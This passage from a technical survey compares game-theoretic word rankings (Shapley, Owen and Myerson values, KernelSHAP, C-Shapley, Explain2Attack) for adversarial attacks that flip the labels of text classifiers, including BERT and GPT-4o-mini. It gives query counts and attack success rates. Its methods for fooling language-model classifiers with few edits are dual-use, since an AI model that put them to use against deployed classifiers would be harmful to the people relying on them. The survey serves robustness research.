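A positive result means that two words contribute more together than separately, and a negative one means that they overlap. The result is −0.35 for "dull" and "tedious", with or without "slow", and zero for either of them paired with "slow". An attacker who knew this would delete both "dull" and "tedious" or leave both alone. The drawback is the number of pairs, which is already 190 in a 20-word sentence. The Shapley–Taylor index extends the idea to larger groups of words.

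The Owen value takes into account groups that are known in advance, such as the phrases a parser finds in a sentence. Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013) describe it as two rounds of bargaining, both using the Shapley value. The groups first divide the total among themselves, and then each group divides its share among its members. *Why Groups Matter*, a 2024 paper on feature attribution, also presents the first round as a separate method, with whole groups as the players.

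Grouping can change the ranking. Suppose the second review describes the film as "dull and tedious" in one phrase and "dreary" in another. The three synonyms together are worth 0.45, and each has a Shapley value of 0.15. The Owen value gives each phrase half the total, so "dreary" receives 0.225, while "dull" and "tedious" receive 0.1125 each. This follows from an axiom that *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) calls symmetry between unions, under which groups that play the same role receive the same amount, whatever their size. The three words have the same effect on the model's output, so "dreary" scores higher only because of the parser's phrase boundaries.

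The main practical benefit of the Owen value is that it takes less computation. A 20-word sentence has 1,048,576 subsets. If it consists of five four-word phrases, the Owen value needs only the 1,152 subsets in which at most one phrase is partly included. *SCAR* (2025), a method for assigning credit within a language model's response during training, uses Owen values for this reason. It treats each token of a very short response as a player and uses a syntax tree to group longer responses into phrases. HEDGE, another method in Mosca and colleagues' review, groups words without a parser. It starts with the whole text, repeatedly splits it where the words interact least, and scores the pieces at each level.

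The Myerson value suits words linked in a graph, such as neighbouring words or words with a grammatical relation. If links connect all the words in a set, directly or through other words in the set, the set keeps its worth. Otherwise, its worth becomes the sum of the worths of its connected parts. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this altered game. In *Agents that Matter* (2026), which compares such values for systems of several AI agents, the Myerson value equals the Shapley value of the original game when the graph has every possible link.

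A player can matter in this game purely because of its links. In an example from *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, one person has a left glove, another has a right glove, and they need an agent to sell the pair for 1. The agent owns nothing, but all three have a Myerson value of 1/3 because the sale requires each of them.

When words overlap, a word that raises the model's confidence can even have a negative Myerson value. Suppose the first review reads "dull, slow, tedious" and only neighbouring words are linked. Without "slow", the other two words are unconnected, so their worth becomes 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 instead of 0.45. Adding "slow" connects them and lowers the worth to 0.55. The Myerson value of "slow" is then −0.017, although the word adds 0.10 to the model's confidence in every setting. "Dull" and "tedious" have values of 0.283 each. Such a graph makes sense only if the model combines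 words along the same links. That is doubtful for BERT, whose attention mechanism can relate any word in a text to any other.

### The value function and the query count

All these methods need a value function, and the choice of that function determines how many queries they use. If v(S) is the target model's confidence, each new subset requires a query. An exact calculation for the eight-word "taxes" sentence would take 256 queries, compared with nine for leave-one-out. Sampling subsets reduces the number of queries but cannot bring it to zero. A Shapley ranking is query-free only if its value function does not use the target model.

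The most direct alternative is a substitute classifier, on which the attacker can compute v(S) as often as they like. An attacker with several substitutes can average their Shapley values, which by linearity gives the Shapley values for the substitutes' average confidence. Some substitutes still require queries to the target to prepare them. SurrogateSHAP, an example in Mosca and colleagues' review, trains a tree-based model to imitate the target and then computes SHAP values on that model.

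A language model can also supply the value function. *TokenShapley* (2025) measures how much each context token contributes to each token of a language model's response, and uses linearity to sum these contributions over a sentence or a whole response. An attacker could use a language model as a substitute classifier by asking it to classify the text and applying the same kind of calculation to the label it gives.

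Asking the language model for a ranking directly would take less computation, but there is evidence that this gives a different result. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, asked GPT-4 to explain a BERT classifier's predictions on SST-2 by ranking the words. Over 83 examples, GPT-4's rankings had an average correlation of 0.71 with a human researcher's, but only 0.07 to 0.23 with four versions of the Shapley value computed on the classifier. In tests of how well each ranking matched the classifier's behaviour, GPT-4 and the researcher did no better than the Shapley values. A ranking that looks sensible to people may therefore not reflect which words the classifier uses.

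Another option is to set aside the individual text and measure what each word contributes to a task across a whole corpus.

### A corpus-level case: choosing a vocabulary

Patel and colleagues used this approach in 2021 to make language models smaller, aiming to keep only the few hundred words a model most needs for a task. The players are all the words in the vocabulary. The worth of a set of words is the validation accuracy of a model trained with a marker for unknown words in place of every word outside the set.

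To estimate a word's Shapley value, they put the vocabulary in a random order and trained two models, one using only the words that come before it and one using those words plus the word itself. The difference in accuracy is one sample of the word's contribution, and the estimate is the average over many random orders. For the Banzhaf index, they included each of the other words with probability one half instead of using a random order.

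With 1,000 candidate words and 100 samples for each, this would require training 200,000 models. Patel and colleagues reduced the computation in two ways. They first discarded rare words, for example keeping the 1,000 most frequent when they wanted a final vocabulary of 100. They also used logistic regression, a simple and fast classifier, to choose the words, and trained an LSTM only to test the final vocabulary.

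The table shows the LSTM's accuracy with 750 words. The baseline is the better of two simple rankings, one by word frequency and one by TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in a document but rare elsewhere.

| Dataset | Task | Original vocabulary | Best baseline | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment | 17,539 | 80.3% | 81.7% | 81.9% |
| CoLA | grammatical acceptability | 9,007 | 63.7% | 63.9% | 64.2% |
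| SNLI | entailment | 42,392 | 83.9% | 84.1% | 84.3% |
| QQP | matching questions | 117,303 | 81.2% | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| AG-News | news topics | 159,697 | 79.6% | 79.9% | 80.2% |
| Yelp | sentiment | 458,705 | 84.5% | 86.7% | 87.0% |

The Shapley ranking beat the baseline on every dataset, by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points. The largest gains were on the two sentiment tasks. Patel and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smallest gains may be noise. On SST-2, the Shapley ranking also beat a ranking by the coefficients of a logistic regression, which takes far less computation.

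Words chosen with logistic regression also worked well for an LSTM, which is encouraging for an attacker because it suggests that some of a word's importance depends on the task and carries over between models. But this result is for a set of 750 words, and an attack depends on the order of the first few. The Shapley and Banzhaf rankings produced similar accuracy even though their top 100 words overlapped by less than 70%, so quite different rankings can score equally well on this test.

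Corpus-level values also measure something different from what an attacker needs. Each word has one score for the whole task, regardless of the surrounding text. And when Patel and colleagues removed a word, they trained a new model, which could learn to rely on other words instead, such as "tedious" in place of "dull". A target model is already trained and cannot adapt in this way when an attacker deletes "dull" from a review. A word can therefore have a low corpus-level value and still be a good word to attack.

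### What it means for a word to be absent

A value function for a single text also needs a rule for handling the words outside S in the model's input. Deleting them brings together words that were apart. Masking avoids this but fills the text with a symbol that the classifier may have rarely seen in training. Resampling replaces them with other words, which also affect the classifier's output.

Lu compared two kinds of resampling. Random resampling takes replacements from other texts in the dataset, while conditional resampling has a language model choose words that fit the remaining ones. In Lu's example, a BERT classifier labelled "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Lu takes the correct ranking to be "confusing" first and "plot" second, but both kinds of resampling often misplaced "plot".

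For example, when a conditional replacement changed "plot is fun but brief" to "practice is fun but brief", the classifier's confidence in the negative label rose from 0.03 to 0.51. Measured against "practice", the word "plot" therefore seems to lower the confidence by 0.48, although the difference is due more to "practice" than to "plot".

Conditional resampling can also give credit to a word the model does not use. Suppose a news classifier uses "Kong" but not "Hong". If "Kong" is absent and "Hong" is present, a language model will almost certainly fill the gap with "Kong". "Hong" alone then seems to be worth as much as the full name, so the Shapley value divides the credit equally between the two words. With masking, "Kong" would get all the credit. An attacker who followed the conditional ranking might waste a replacement on "Hong".

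Lu addresses this by giving less weight to replacements that are informative in themselves. In each sample, the method multiplies the model's confidence without the original word by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is close to 1 when the replacement leaves the model uncertain about the label. Lu tested the rankings on five datasets by replacing the top 10% to 50% of words with padding and measuring the change in the model's confidence. This test resembles an attack that can change many words. The weighted versions did better than the unweighted ones throughout, and random resampling beat conditional resampling on SST-2, Yelp and SNLI.

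But the weighting breaks the axioms. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 with or without a word, and the weight is 0.8. The word's score is 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.18, but the dummy axiom requires it to be zero. Lu's rankings still improved, which is another sign that satisfying the axioms doesn't make a ranking useful.

Most word-level attacks replace words with synonyms, so the relevant form of absence is replacement. The image study by Wang and colleagues includes a value function of this kind. Its players are the changes to the pixels, and the worth of a set is the model's output when only those changes are made. A text version would use one planned replacement for each word and measure the effect of each subset of replacements. If the attacker planned to replace "dull" with "dreary" and the model treated the two words alike, "dull" would have a value of zero, compared with 0.225 in the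 first review when absence means deletion.

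## Approximating Shapley values, and attacks that use them

An exact Shapley ranking requires the model's output for every subset of the words, and a 20-word sentence has 1,048,576 subsets. At 10 milliseconds per subset, the calculation would take about three hours. Every extra word doubles the time, so a 30-word sentence would take four months. In practice, anyone ranking words this way has to estimate the values from a small share of the subsets.

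### Sampling random orders

A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which words can be added, so the simplest estimate averages over a random sample of orders. For each order, the program starts with an empty text, adds the words one at a time and records how much each changes the model's confidence. A word's estimate is the mean of its recorded changes over m orders.

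For 20 words, 200 orders take about 4,000 model evaluations (3,802 if the program stores the results for the empty and full texts). The error falls with the square root of the number of orders, m, so halving it takes four times as many orders. In the first film review from the previous section, "dull" adds 0.40 to the model's confidence in half of the orders and 0.05 in the other half. These contributions have a standard deviation of 0.175, which gives a standard error of 0.035 with 25 orders and 0.0175 with 100.

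The true values of "dull" and "slow" are 0.225 and 0.10, so 25 orders will nearly always rank them correctly. Words with similar values are much harder to rank. If two words had values only 0.01 apart, and their contributions varied as much as those of "dull", reducing the standard error of the difference to half the gap would take about 2,450 orders, or nearly 50,000 evaluations for a 20-word text.

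### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, replaces the orders with a regression. It looks for the values φ_i that best predict the worth of each subset by simple addition, minimising

Σ_S π(S) · [v(S) − Σ_{i ∈ S} φ_i]²

with v(∅) set to zero and the values required to add up to v(N), the worth of the full text. The weight of a subset is

π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]

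where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. These weights favour very small and very large subsets. If the program draws subsets of a 20-word text in proportion to π, about 30% of them contain either a single word or all words but one.

With these weights, a regression on all the subsets gives the exact Shapley values. The three-word review has six subsets besides the empty and full texts. All six have the same weight, and the regression gives 0.225 for "dull", 0.225 for "tedious" and 0.10 for "slow".

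A regression on only some of the subsets can badly misrank words. Suppose the sample contains "dull", "slow" and "dull, slow", which are worth 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50. The regression fits these perfectly by giving "dull" 0.40 and "slow" 0.10, which leaves 0.05 for "tedious". A sample with "tedious" in place of "dull" would swap the scores of those two words. They matter equally, but which one ranks first and which ranks last depends on the sample.

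### Different seeds, different rankings

The same problem occurs with real classifiers. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) ranked the words of the same texts five times, changing only the random seed that determines the sample. It used BERT classifiers and 500 texts each from Yelp reviews and MNLI, a textual entailment dataset. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings from two runs, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

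| Method | Yelp: correlation | Yelp: shared words in top 5 | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: correlation | MNLI: shared words in top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 | 0.52 | 3.19 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 | 0.76 | 4.08 |
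| 25 random orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 | 0.75 | 3.54 |

With 200 samples, a common setting, two runs on a Yelp review shared only about one of their top five words. An attacker who changes two or three words would often pick different ones with a different seed. The method in the last row is slower than it looks, because each order requires a pass through the whole text. It took longer than KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples.

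The correlation is computed over the whole ranking, but an attacker mostly needs the first few words. On Yelp, 25 random orders gave a much higher correlation than 8,000 KernelSHAP samples but a slightly smaller overlap in the top five words.

Agreement also fell as texts got longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues attribute this to single words and short phrases that have a large effect on the label. A small sample may contain few subsets with such a phrase intact, so the estimate depends heavily on which subsets it includes.

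Many of the sampled texts are also badly damaged. *Double Trouble* (2021) found that deleting one token lowered a classifier's accuracy on SST, the film-review dataset, by 3.5 percentage points from 87.8%, while deleting about half of the tokens, as LIME does, lowered it by 16.4 points. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, the drops were 1.1 and 17.9 points. Larger changes are easier to measure, but some may occur only because the classifier handles fragments poorly. Leave-one-out avoids most of this damage and gives the same ranking every time.

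### Using only nearby words

L-Shapley and C-Shapley, which Jianbo Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, assume that a word interacts mainly with its neighbours. L-Shapley computes a word's Shapley value using only the words in a small window around it. C-Shapley further restricts the calculation to unbroken runs of words that include the word, comparing each run with and without that word.

With a window of two words on each side, L-Shapley needs 272 different subsets for a 20-word text and C-Shapley needs 159. Neither method samples at random, so their results don't vary with the random seed.

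However, both methods miss overlaps between distant words. Suppose the review reads "dull, slow, tedious" and the window covers one word on each side. L-Shapley leaves out "tedious" when it scores "dull", and leaves out "dull" when it scores "tedious", so each gets 0.40 instead of its true Shapley value of 0.225. A word that always adds 0.30 would rank below both, although its true value is higher. This matters in practice because long reviews often repeat the same judgement several sentences apart.

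### Coalitions of one size

A different restriction is to use only subsets, or coalitions, with a fixed number of members. Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, treat every coalition of another size as worth zero. In the Shapley formula, only coalitions of the chosen size c then contribute, which leaves

φ_i = (1/n) · [mean worth of the coalitions with i − mean worth of those without i]

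The factor 1/n is the same for every player, so it doesn't affect the ranking and Pope and Fern omit it.

An attacker would naturally set c to the number of words the attack will change. The worth of a coalition here is the fall in confidence when the attacker deletes all its words. Setting c = 1 gives the leave-one-out ranking, because each word's score is the fall from deleting it minus the average fall from deleting each of the others. With c = 2, the bracketed difference in the first review is 0.15 for both "dull" and "tedious" and −0.30 for "slow", so the attacker deletes the two synonyms, which are the best pair to delete.

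The method also works on the second review in the previous section, where the ordinary Shapley ranking failed. That review contained three interchangeable synonyms worth 0.45 together, and the words "slow" and "long", worth 0.10 each. With c = 2, "slow" and "long" each score 0.075 and the synonyms each score −0.05, so the attacker deletes "slow" and "long" and lowers confidence by 0.20. With c = 3, the synonyms each score 0.025 and the other two words each score −0.0375, so the attacker deletes all three synonyms and lowers confidence by 0.45. These are the largest drops possible with two and three deletions.

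These scores are still averages, so the highest-scoring words won't always be the best combination to change. The attacker also has to decide in advance how many words to change. Even so, dividing credit fairly is a different problem from planning an attack, and fixing the number of words addresses that mismatch more directly than a better estimate of the ordinary Shapley value would.

### Predicting the values in one pass

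Yang and colleagues addressed unstable estimates by computing good ones for a training set and training a second model to predict them. They computed Shapley values with 25 random orders for 25,000 Yelp reviews and used existing values of the same kind for 9,815 MNLI texts. They then trained a BERT model with one extra linear layer to output a score for every token, using the squared difference from the computed values as the loss. The predictor scores a new text in one pass, without using the classifier.

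The table compares several methods with the 25-order estimates, which stand in for the exact values.

| Method | Yelp: correlation | MNLI: correlation |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 2 random orders | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 3 random orders | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Trained predictor | 0.61 | 0.42 |
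| Another run with 25 random orders | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The predictor takes less than 50 milliseconds per text, compared with 3.5 seconds for KernelSHAP with 200 samples on Yelp. Its accuracy is modest, about that of three random orders on Yelp and two on MNLI. When Yang and colleagues masked the words that each method ranked highest, the classifier's accuracy fell more with the predictor than with KernelSHAP with 200 samples, but less than with the slower methods.

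The predictor gives the same ranking every time for a given text, but training brings back some of the randomness. Two predictors trained on the same data with different seeds had a correlation of 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI.

Yang and colleagues also applied the classifier and predictor trained on Yelp to a different kind of text, SST-2 film reviews. The predictor still worked, and its correlation with the 25-order estimates was about 0.50, slightly above the 0.46 for KernelSHAP with 100 samples. The classifier was the same for Yelp and SST-2, so this result doesn't show whether a predictor trained on one model's Shapley values would work for another model.

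Other one-pass rankers don't learn from Shapley values. For example, Explain2Attack, by Hossam and colleagues, trains a selector to identify the words that a substitute model's predictions depend on.

### Computing time or queries

The value of these savings depends on whose model the attacker evaluates. On the attacker's own model, 4,000 evaluations at 10 milliseconds each take only 40 seconds. On the target model, they are 4,000 queries. For a 20-word sentence, the counts are:

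| Ranking method | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| All subsets | 1,048,576 |
| 200 random orders | about 4,000 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | about 2,000 |
| L-Shapley, two words on each side | 272 |
| C-Shapley, two words on each side | 159 |
| Leave-one-out | 21 |

Even C-Shapley needs more than seven times as many queries as leave-one-out. On an average Yelp review, KernelSHAP with 200 samples needs only somewhat more queries than leave-one-out, which needs 153, but its ranking is too unstable to be of much use.

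A trained predictor needs no queries to rank a new text, but training it can take millions. Yang and colleagues found that about 5,000 Yelp reviews were enough to train one well. Computing 25 orders for each review on the target model would take about 19 million queries. The attacker would have to attack about 124,000 reviews before the predictor used fewer queries in total than leave-one-out. Doing the same computation on the attacker's own model needs no queries to the target, but at 184 seconds per review it would take one data-centre GPU nearly eleven days.

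### Shapley-guided search for counterfactuals

Pope and Fern used their fixed-size coalitions to generate counterfactuals, texts with a few edits that change a classifier's label. Unlike an adversarial text, a counterfactual may also change the label a person would give, so "dull" can become "exciting". Their method, CLOSS, has full access to the target model, including its gradients, and its value function uses the target's outputs.

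CLOSS shifts the text's numerical representation towards the other label in 30 steps. For each step, it then uses a language model to generate one new word per position, giving 30 candidates per position. It keeps only the 15% of positions with the greatest effect, as estimated from gradients. The players in the game are individual substitutions, such as replacing "dull" with "exciting", rather than the original words. A coalition's worth is how far its substitutions together move the prediction towards the other label. CLOSS then combines the substitutions with the highest Shapley values in a beam search that keeps the 15 best partial solutions at each step.

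Each coalition contains half the maximum number of changes, or about four substitutions in a 57-word review. One query therefore helps score about four substitutions. To include each substitution in five coalitions on average, CLOSS needs 2 × 5 × 30 = 300 queries, regardless of the length of the text. Testing every substitution separately would take about 258 queries for a 57-word review and 968 for a 215-word review. CLOSS needs fewer queries for the longer review, but its coalitions there would contain about 16 substitutions, which makes each one's effect harder to isolate.

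Pope and Fern tested CLOSS on 1,000 IMDB reviews of up to 100 words and on QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a passage answers a question. The comparison version orders the substitutions by gradient saliency instead of Shapley values.

| Dataset and target | Failures with Shapley values | Failures without | Words changed with Shapley values | Words changed without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
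| IMDB, BERT | 4.1% | 11.6% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 4.2% | 9.4% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| QNLI, BERT | 3.5% | 6.4% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| QNLI, RoBERTa | 5.1% | 7.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |

The Shapley values helped in every case, and widening the beam search did not close the gap on IMDB. But the gradient score applies to a position, so all 30 candidates at that position get the same score. The Shapley values both distinguish between candidates and account for combinations, and the test doesn't separate these two advantages. Ranking the substitutions by testing each one alone would have been a better comparison.

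The tests also include attacks that rank words by leave-one-out but find replacements differently. TextFooler, without its usual limits on changes in meaning, failed on 21.0% of the IMDB reviews against BERT and averaged 426 queries, while CLOSS failed on 4.1% and averaged 537. Part of that difference must come from CLOSS's access to gradients, which guide its choice of both positions and candidates.

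Estimates of Shapley values gave fairly stable results once each substitution appeared in at least five coalitions on average, and using many more coalitions barely reduced failures. On longer IMDB reviews, using more queries for the estimates reduced the total number of queries because the search found a solution sooner. Pope and Fern mention L-Shapley and C-Shapley as possible ways to reduce the number of queries further.

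### Words in a citation network

In *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers that combine texts with the links between them. In their datasets, each node is a scientific paper with a short text, and each link is a citation. A language model encodes the texts, and a graph neural network combines each paper's encoding with those of its neighbours to predict the paper's subject. Changing the words of one paper can therefore change the predicted subjects of others.

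Their attack, IMDGA, ranks words by a Shapley value that takes this into account. The worth of a set of words depends on the sum of the target model's scores for the correct labels of the paper and all its neighbours. To estimate the values, the attack masks sampled groups of words and queries the target model. It then replaces the highest-ranked words with suggestions from a masked language model. If the paper's predicted label still hasn't changed, it removes some links, also chosen by Shapley values.

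On Cora, a small citation network, IMDGA succeeded on 94.4% of the papers it attacked when BERT encoded the texts. HLBB and TextHoaxer, the two hard-label text attacks, which use only the model's predicted labels, both reached 32.4%. On the much larger ogbn-arxiv network, IMDGA succeeded on 45.6% and TextHoaxer on 22.2%. Unlike the text attacks, IMDGA uses the model's scores and can remove links, so these gaps are weak evidence about the word ranking.

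A better test comes from versions of IMDGA that change only text. The table shows success rates with BERT as the encoder.

| Words to change | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Shapley values | 65.9% | 62.2% | 58.8% |
| Random | 29.1% | 33.2% | 23.4% |

Fan and colleagues compare the random version with the full attack, which succeeded on 92.1% of Cora papers in this test. This overstates the ranking's contribution because the random version also removes no links. The text-only difference is still 29 to 37 percentage points, so choosing the right words matters, but any reasonable ranking should beat a random one. A comparison with a leave-one-out ranking that also added up the scores for neighbouring papers would show whether the Shapley calculation improves the attack enough to justify its extra queries.

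### One ranking for many texts

Computing Shapley values once and reusing them spreads the cost over many attacks. Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Language Deception*, a study presented at the ICCS conference, did this for attacks that aim to produce a particular wrong label. They computed SHAP values on a small set of held-out texts and averaged them into a list of word scores for each class. To move a text from class A to class B, the attack changes words with the largest difference

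ΔS(w) = S_A(w) − S_B(w)

where S_A(w) is the average score of word w for class A.

In one example, GPT-4o-mini classified a news item about funding for New York schools as world news. The word "state" had a score of 0.021 for that class and −0.019 for business, a difference of 0.04, the largest in the text. Replacing the word with "commonwealth" changed the label to business.

The value function again uses the target's outputs. For a BERT classifier, these are the class probabilities. For the chat models OpenChat and GPT-4o-mini, the attacker asks for a single digit that stands for a class and reads the log probabilities of the possible digits, which requires an interface that returns them. The attacker can then rank the words of a new text without queries, but the ranking depends on earlier queries to the target for 100 news items from AG News or 40 Polish Wikipedia articles.

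Success rates were low, partly because Gniewkowski and colleagues accepted only altered texts at least 95% similar to the original. When any wrong label counted as a success, synonym replacement succeeded on 2.3% of new AG News items against BERT, 7.4% against OpenChat and 7.7% against GPT-4o-mini. On the 100 items used to compute the ranking, the rate against GPT-4o-mini was 11%. The difference is about three texts, which is little evidence that the ranking worked less well on new items. On the Polish articles, synonym attacks on the two chat models almost never succeeded.

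Subtracting the scores for the desired class raised the average success rate for a chosen wrong label on AG News from 0.7% to 2.3% against BERT with synonyms. It made almost no difference against OpenChat, where the rate was 2.7% without it and 2.6% with it. Gniewkowski and colleagues conclude that their approach needs far fewer queries than a brute-force search, but they give no query counts.

The study does not include a comparison with leave-one-out. Gniewkowski's doctoral dissertation, *Rigorous Evaluation* (2025), comes closer by testing a reused SHAP ranking against TextFooler, which queries the target to rank each text's words. All the target models in this test are BERT classifiers. The table gives success rates under the same 95% similarity requirement.

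| Dataset | Average words | TextFooler | Reused ranking, synonyms | Reused ranking, deleted letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 16.7% | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Multi_Emo (Polish reviews) | 129 | 1.3% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Wiki_PL (Polish articles) | 186 | 0.3% | 2.9% | 9.5% |
| Enron (spam detection) | 201 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| IMDB | 211 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 11.9% |

The synonym column is the fairest comparison, since TextFooler also uses synonyms. The two attacks are almost equal on three datasets. On IMDB, the gap is about one review out of 1,800. Deleting letters works better on the longer texts, but that advantage comes from the edit rather than the ranking.

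TextFooler may lead by so much on AG News because Gniewkowski's attack can seldom use the highest-ranked words. For world news, the top five were "nairobi", "nepal", "jakarta", "thailand" and "jordan". Few short news items contain any of these words, and the attack doesn't change named entities anyway. About half of TextFooler's successes on AG News did change named entities. Without those successes, its rate would be about 8%, still well above 2.3%.

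Whether the reused ranking saves queries depends on how precisely the attacker estimates it. For IMDB, Gniewkowski used 200 held-out reviews for the ranking and attacked 1,800 others. At 2,000 evaluations per held-out review, the preparation would take 400,000 queries, or 222 per attacked review, compared with 212 for leave-one-out. At 200 evaluations, it would take 22 per attacked review. So few evaluations give an unstable ranking for a single text, but averaging over many texts removes some of the noise for common words. It would help little with rare words, which may appear in only one or two held-out texts.

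### The missing comparison

Gniewkowski and colleagues' test comes closest to directly comparing a game-theoretic ranking with query-based importance, but its value function uses the target's outputs. The attacks by Pope and Fern and by Fan and colleagues also use the target model in their value functions. A literature search found no paper that ranks words or phrases by a game-theoretic score without querying the target and tests the result against a query-based ranking.

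A useful test would compare at least three rankings with the same replacement step: Shapley values on a substitute model, leave-one-out scores on the same substitute, and leave-one-out scores on the target. The difference between the last two would show how much the attacker loses by using a substitute, and the difference between the first two would show whether Shapley values recover any of that loss. Shapley values need many more evaluations than leave-one-out scores, but these would run on the substitute, so they would add only computing time and no queries to the target.

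## Explain2Attack: importance learned on a different dataset

Explain2Attack, which Hossam and colleagues published in 2020, ranks words with a neural network trained on a different dataset from the target classifier's. It is meant for attackers who can query the classifier but don't have its training data. To attack a film-review classifier, for example, they can train the ranker on Yelp's business reviews. This assumes that people use similar words to praise and complain, whatever they are reviewing.

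### Training the selector

The ranker follows L2X, a method from *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) for explaining classifiers. L2X trains two networks together. The first, the selector, picks k words from the whole text. The second predicts the label from only those words.

The aim is to maximise the mutual information between the chosen words X_S and the label Y, which measures how much knowing the words reduces uncertainty about the label:

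I(X_S; Y) = E[log P(Y | X_S)] + constant

P(Y | X_S) is the true probability of the label given the chosen words, which is unknown in practice. The second network supplies an estimate, Q(Y | X_S). On average, the log of the estimate cannot exceed the log of the true probability:

E[log Q(Y | X_S)] ≤ E[log P(Y | X_S)]

The left-hand side, plus the constant, is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information. Training raises this bound by adjusting both networks.

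There are about 5 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 words from a 215-word review, so the program has to sample. But a sampled word is either in or out, and a small change to the selector usually leaves the choice the same, which gives the training no gradient to follow. L2X solves this with Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the hard choice with a soft one. The selector gives each word a probability p_i. The program adds random noise G_i from a Gumbel distribution and computes

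C_i = exp((log p_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + G_j)/τ)

Taking the word with the highest log p_i + G_i would pick word i with probability p_i. The formula replaces that pick with weights that add up to 1, and a lower temperature τ puts more of the weight on the word with the highest score. If two words have noisy scores of 1.0 and 0.8, their weights are 0.55 and 0.45 when τ is 1. When τ is 0.1, as in L2X, they are 0.88 and 0.12. The program repeats this k times, keeps each word's largest weight and multiplies the word's vector by it. Every step is smooth, so the gradient reaches the selector.

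After training, Hossam and colleagues discard the second network. To rank the words of a new text, they run the selector once and use its logits, the raw scores from its last layer, as importance scores.

L2X normally trains on the outputs of the classifier it is meant to explain. Explain2Attack instead uses the labels that come with the substitute dataset, so its training needs no queries. The selector therefore learns which words signal a positive or negative review in general, but nothing about the target model.

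### What the scores measure

The words that best predict a label are not always the best ones to attack. In the earlier review with "dull", "tedious" and "slow", the most informative pair is "dull" and "slow", which gives a confidence of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for the two synonyms. But the best pair to delete is the two synonyms.

The Gumbel-Softmax approximation happens to avoid this mistake because it makes its k picks independently, with the same probabilities each time, so it cannot choose words as a pair. If the second network's confidence follows the figures for this review and k is 2, the best probabilities are about 0.44 for each synonym and 0.13 for "slow". The logits then rank the two synonyms first, which is the order the attacker wants.

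A more serious problem is that the selector can learn to signal the class to the second network through its choice of features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) trained L2X to pick a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the second network still identified 96% of the digits. The selector had in effect classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. With text, a selector could pick "film" in positive reviews and "movie" in negative ones, and those choices would be useless to an attacker.

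Jethani and colleagues also prove that the selector that scores best on this measure can leave out features that determine which other features matter. In "Unlike the sequel, which is dull, this is a delight", it could pick "delight" and skip "unlike", because it uses the whole sentence to choose.

The original tests of L2X suggest that such codes were not a major problem on film reviews. Chen and colleagues gave ten selected words from each IMDB review to the convolutional network they were explaining, which had not been trained alongside the selector. Its prediction from those words matched its prediction from the full review more than 90% of the time. People who read only the ten words agreed with the network on 84.4% of reviews. An arbitrary code would not have produced such high agreement, because neither the network nor the readers had learned it. Hossam and colleagues report no such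 check for selectors applied to another dataset.

### Comparison with TextFooler

Only the ranking is query-free. Explain2Attack still tests each synonym on the target model, as TextFooler does.

Hossam and colleagues attacked BERT, a convolutional network (WordCNN) and a recurrent network (WordLSTM). All three datasets contain film reviews, which average 215 words in IMDB, 100 in Amazon MR and 20 in MR.

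| Target and dataset | Accuracy before attack | After TextFooler | After Explain2Attack | TextFooler queries | Explain2Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 92.18% | 11.88% | 11.32% | 980.5 | 873.5 |
| BERT, MR | 89.97% | 13.59% | 13.34% | 181.6 | 184.1 |
| WordCNN, IMDB | 87.32% | 0.60% | 0.61% | 444.0 | 404.5 |
| WordCNN, Amazon MR | 90.14% | 3.92% | 3.97% | 378.7 | 349.4 |
| WordCNN, MR | 79.85% | 1.50% | 1.31% | 112.8 | 108.7 |
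| WordLSTM, IMDB | 88.78% | 0.04% | 0.06% | 500.2 | 440.5 |
| WordLSTM, Amazon MR | 91.30% | 2.15% | 2.38% | 392.7 | 369.3 |
| WordLSTM, MR | 81.82% | 2.06% | 2.27% | 117.5 | 114.2 |

The two attacks are about equally successful, and Explain2Attack needs 3% to 12% fewer queries in every case except BERT on MR. The reduction grows with text length, which Hossam and colleagues present as a main advantage of the method.

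However, Explain2Attack would save many more queries if its ranking were as good as TextFooler's. Both attacks need the target's output for the original text, so ranking without queries should save about one query per word. The next table compares this possible saving with the actual one. It also shows how many more queries Explain2Attack uses on replacements than TextFooler, and how many more words it changes. The estimates use average text lengths.

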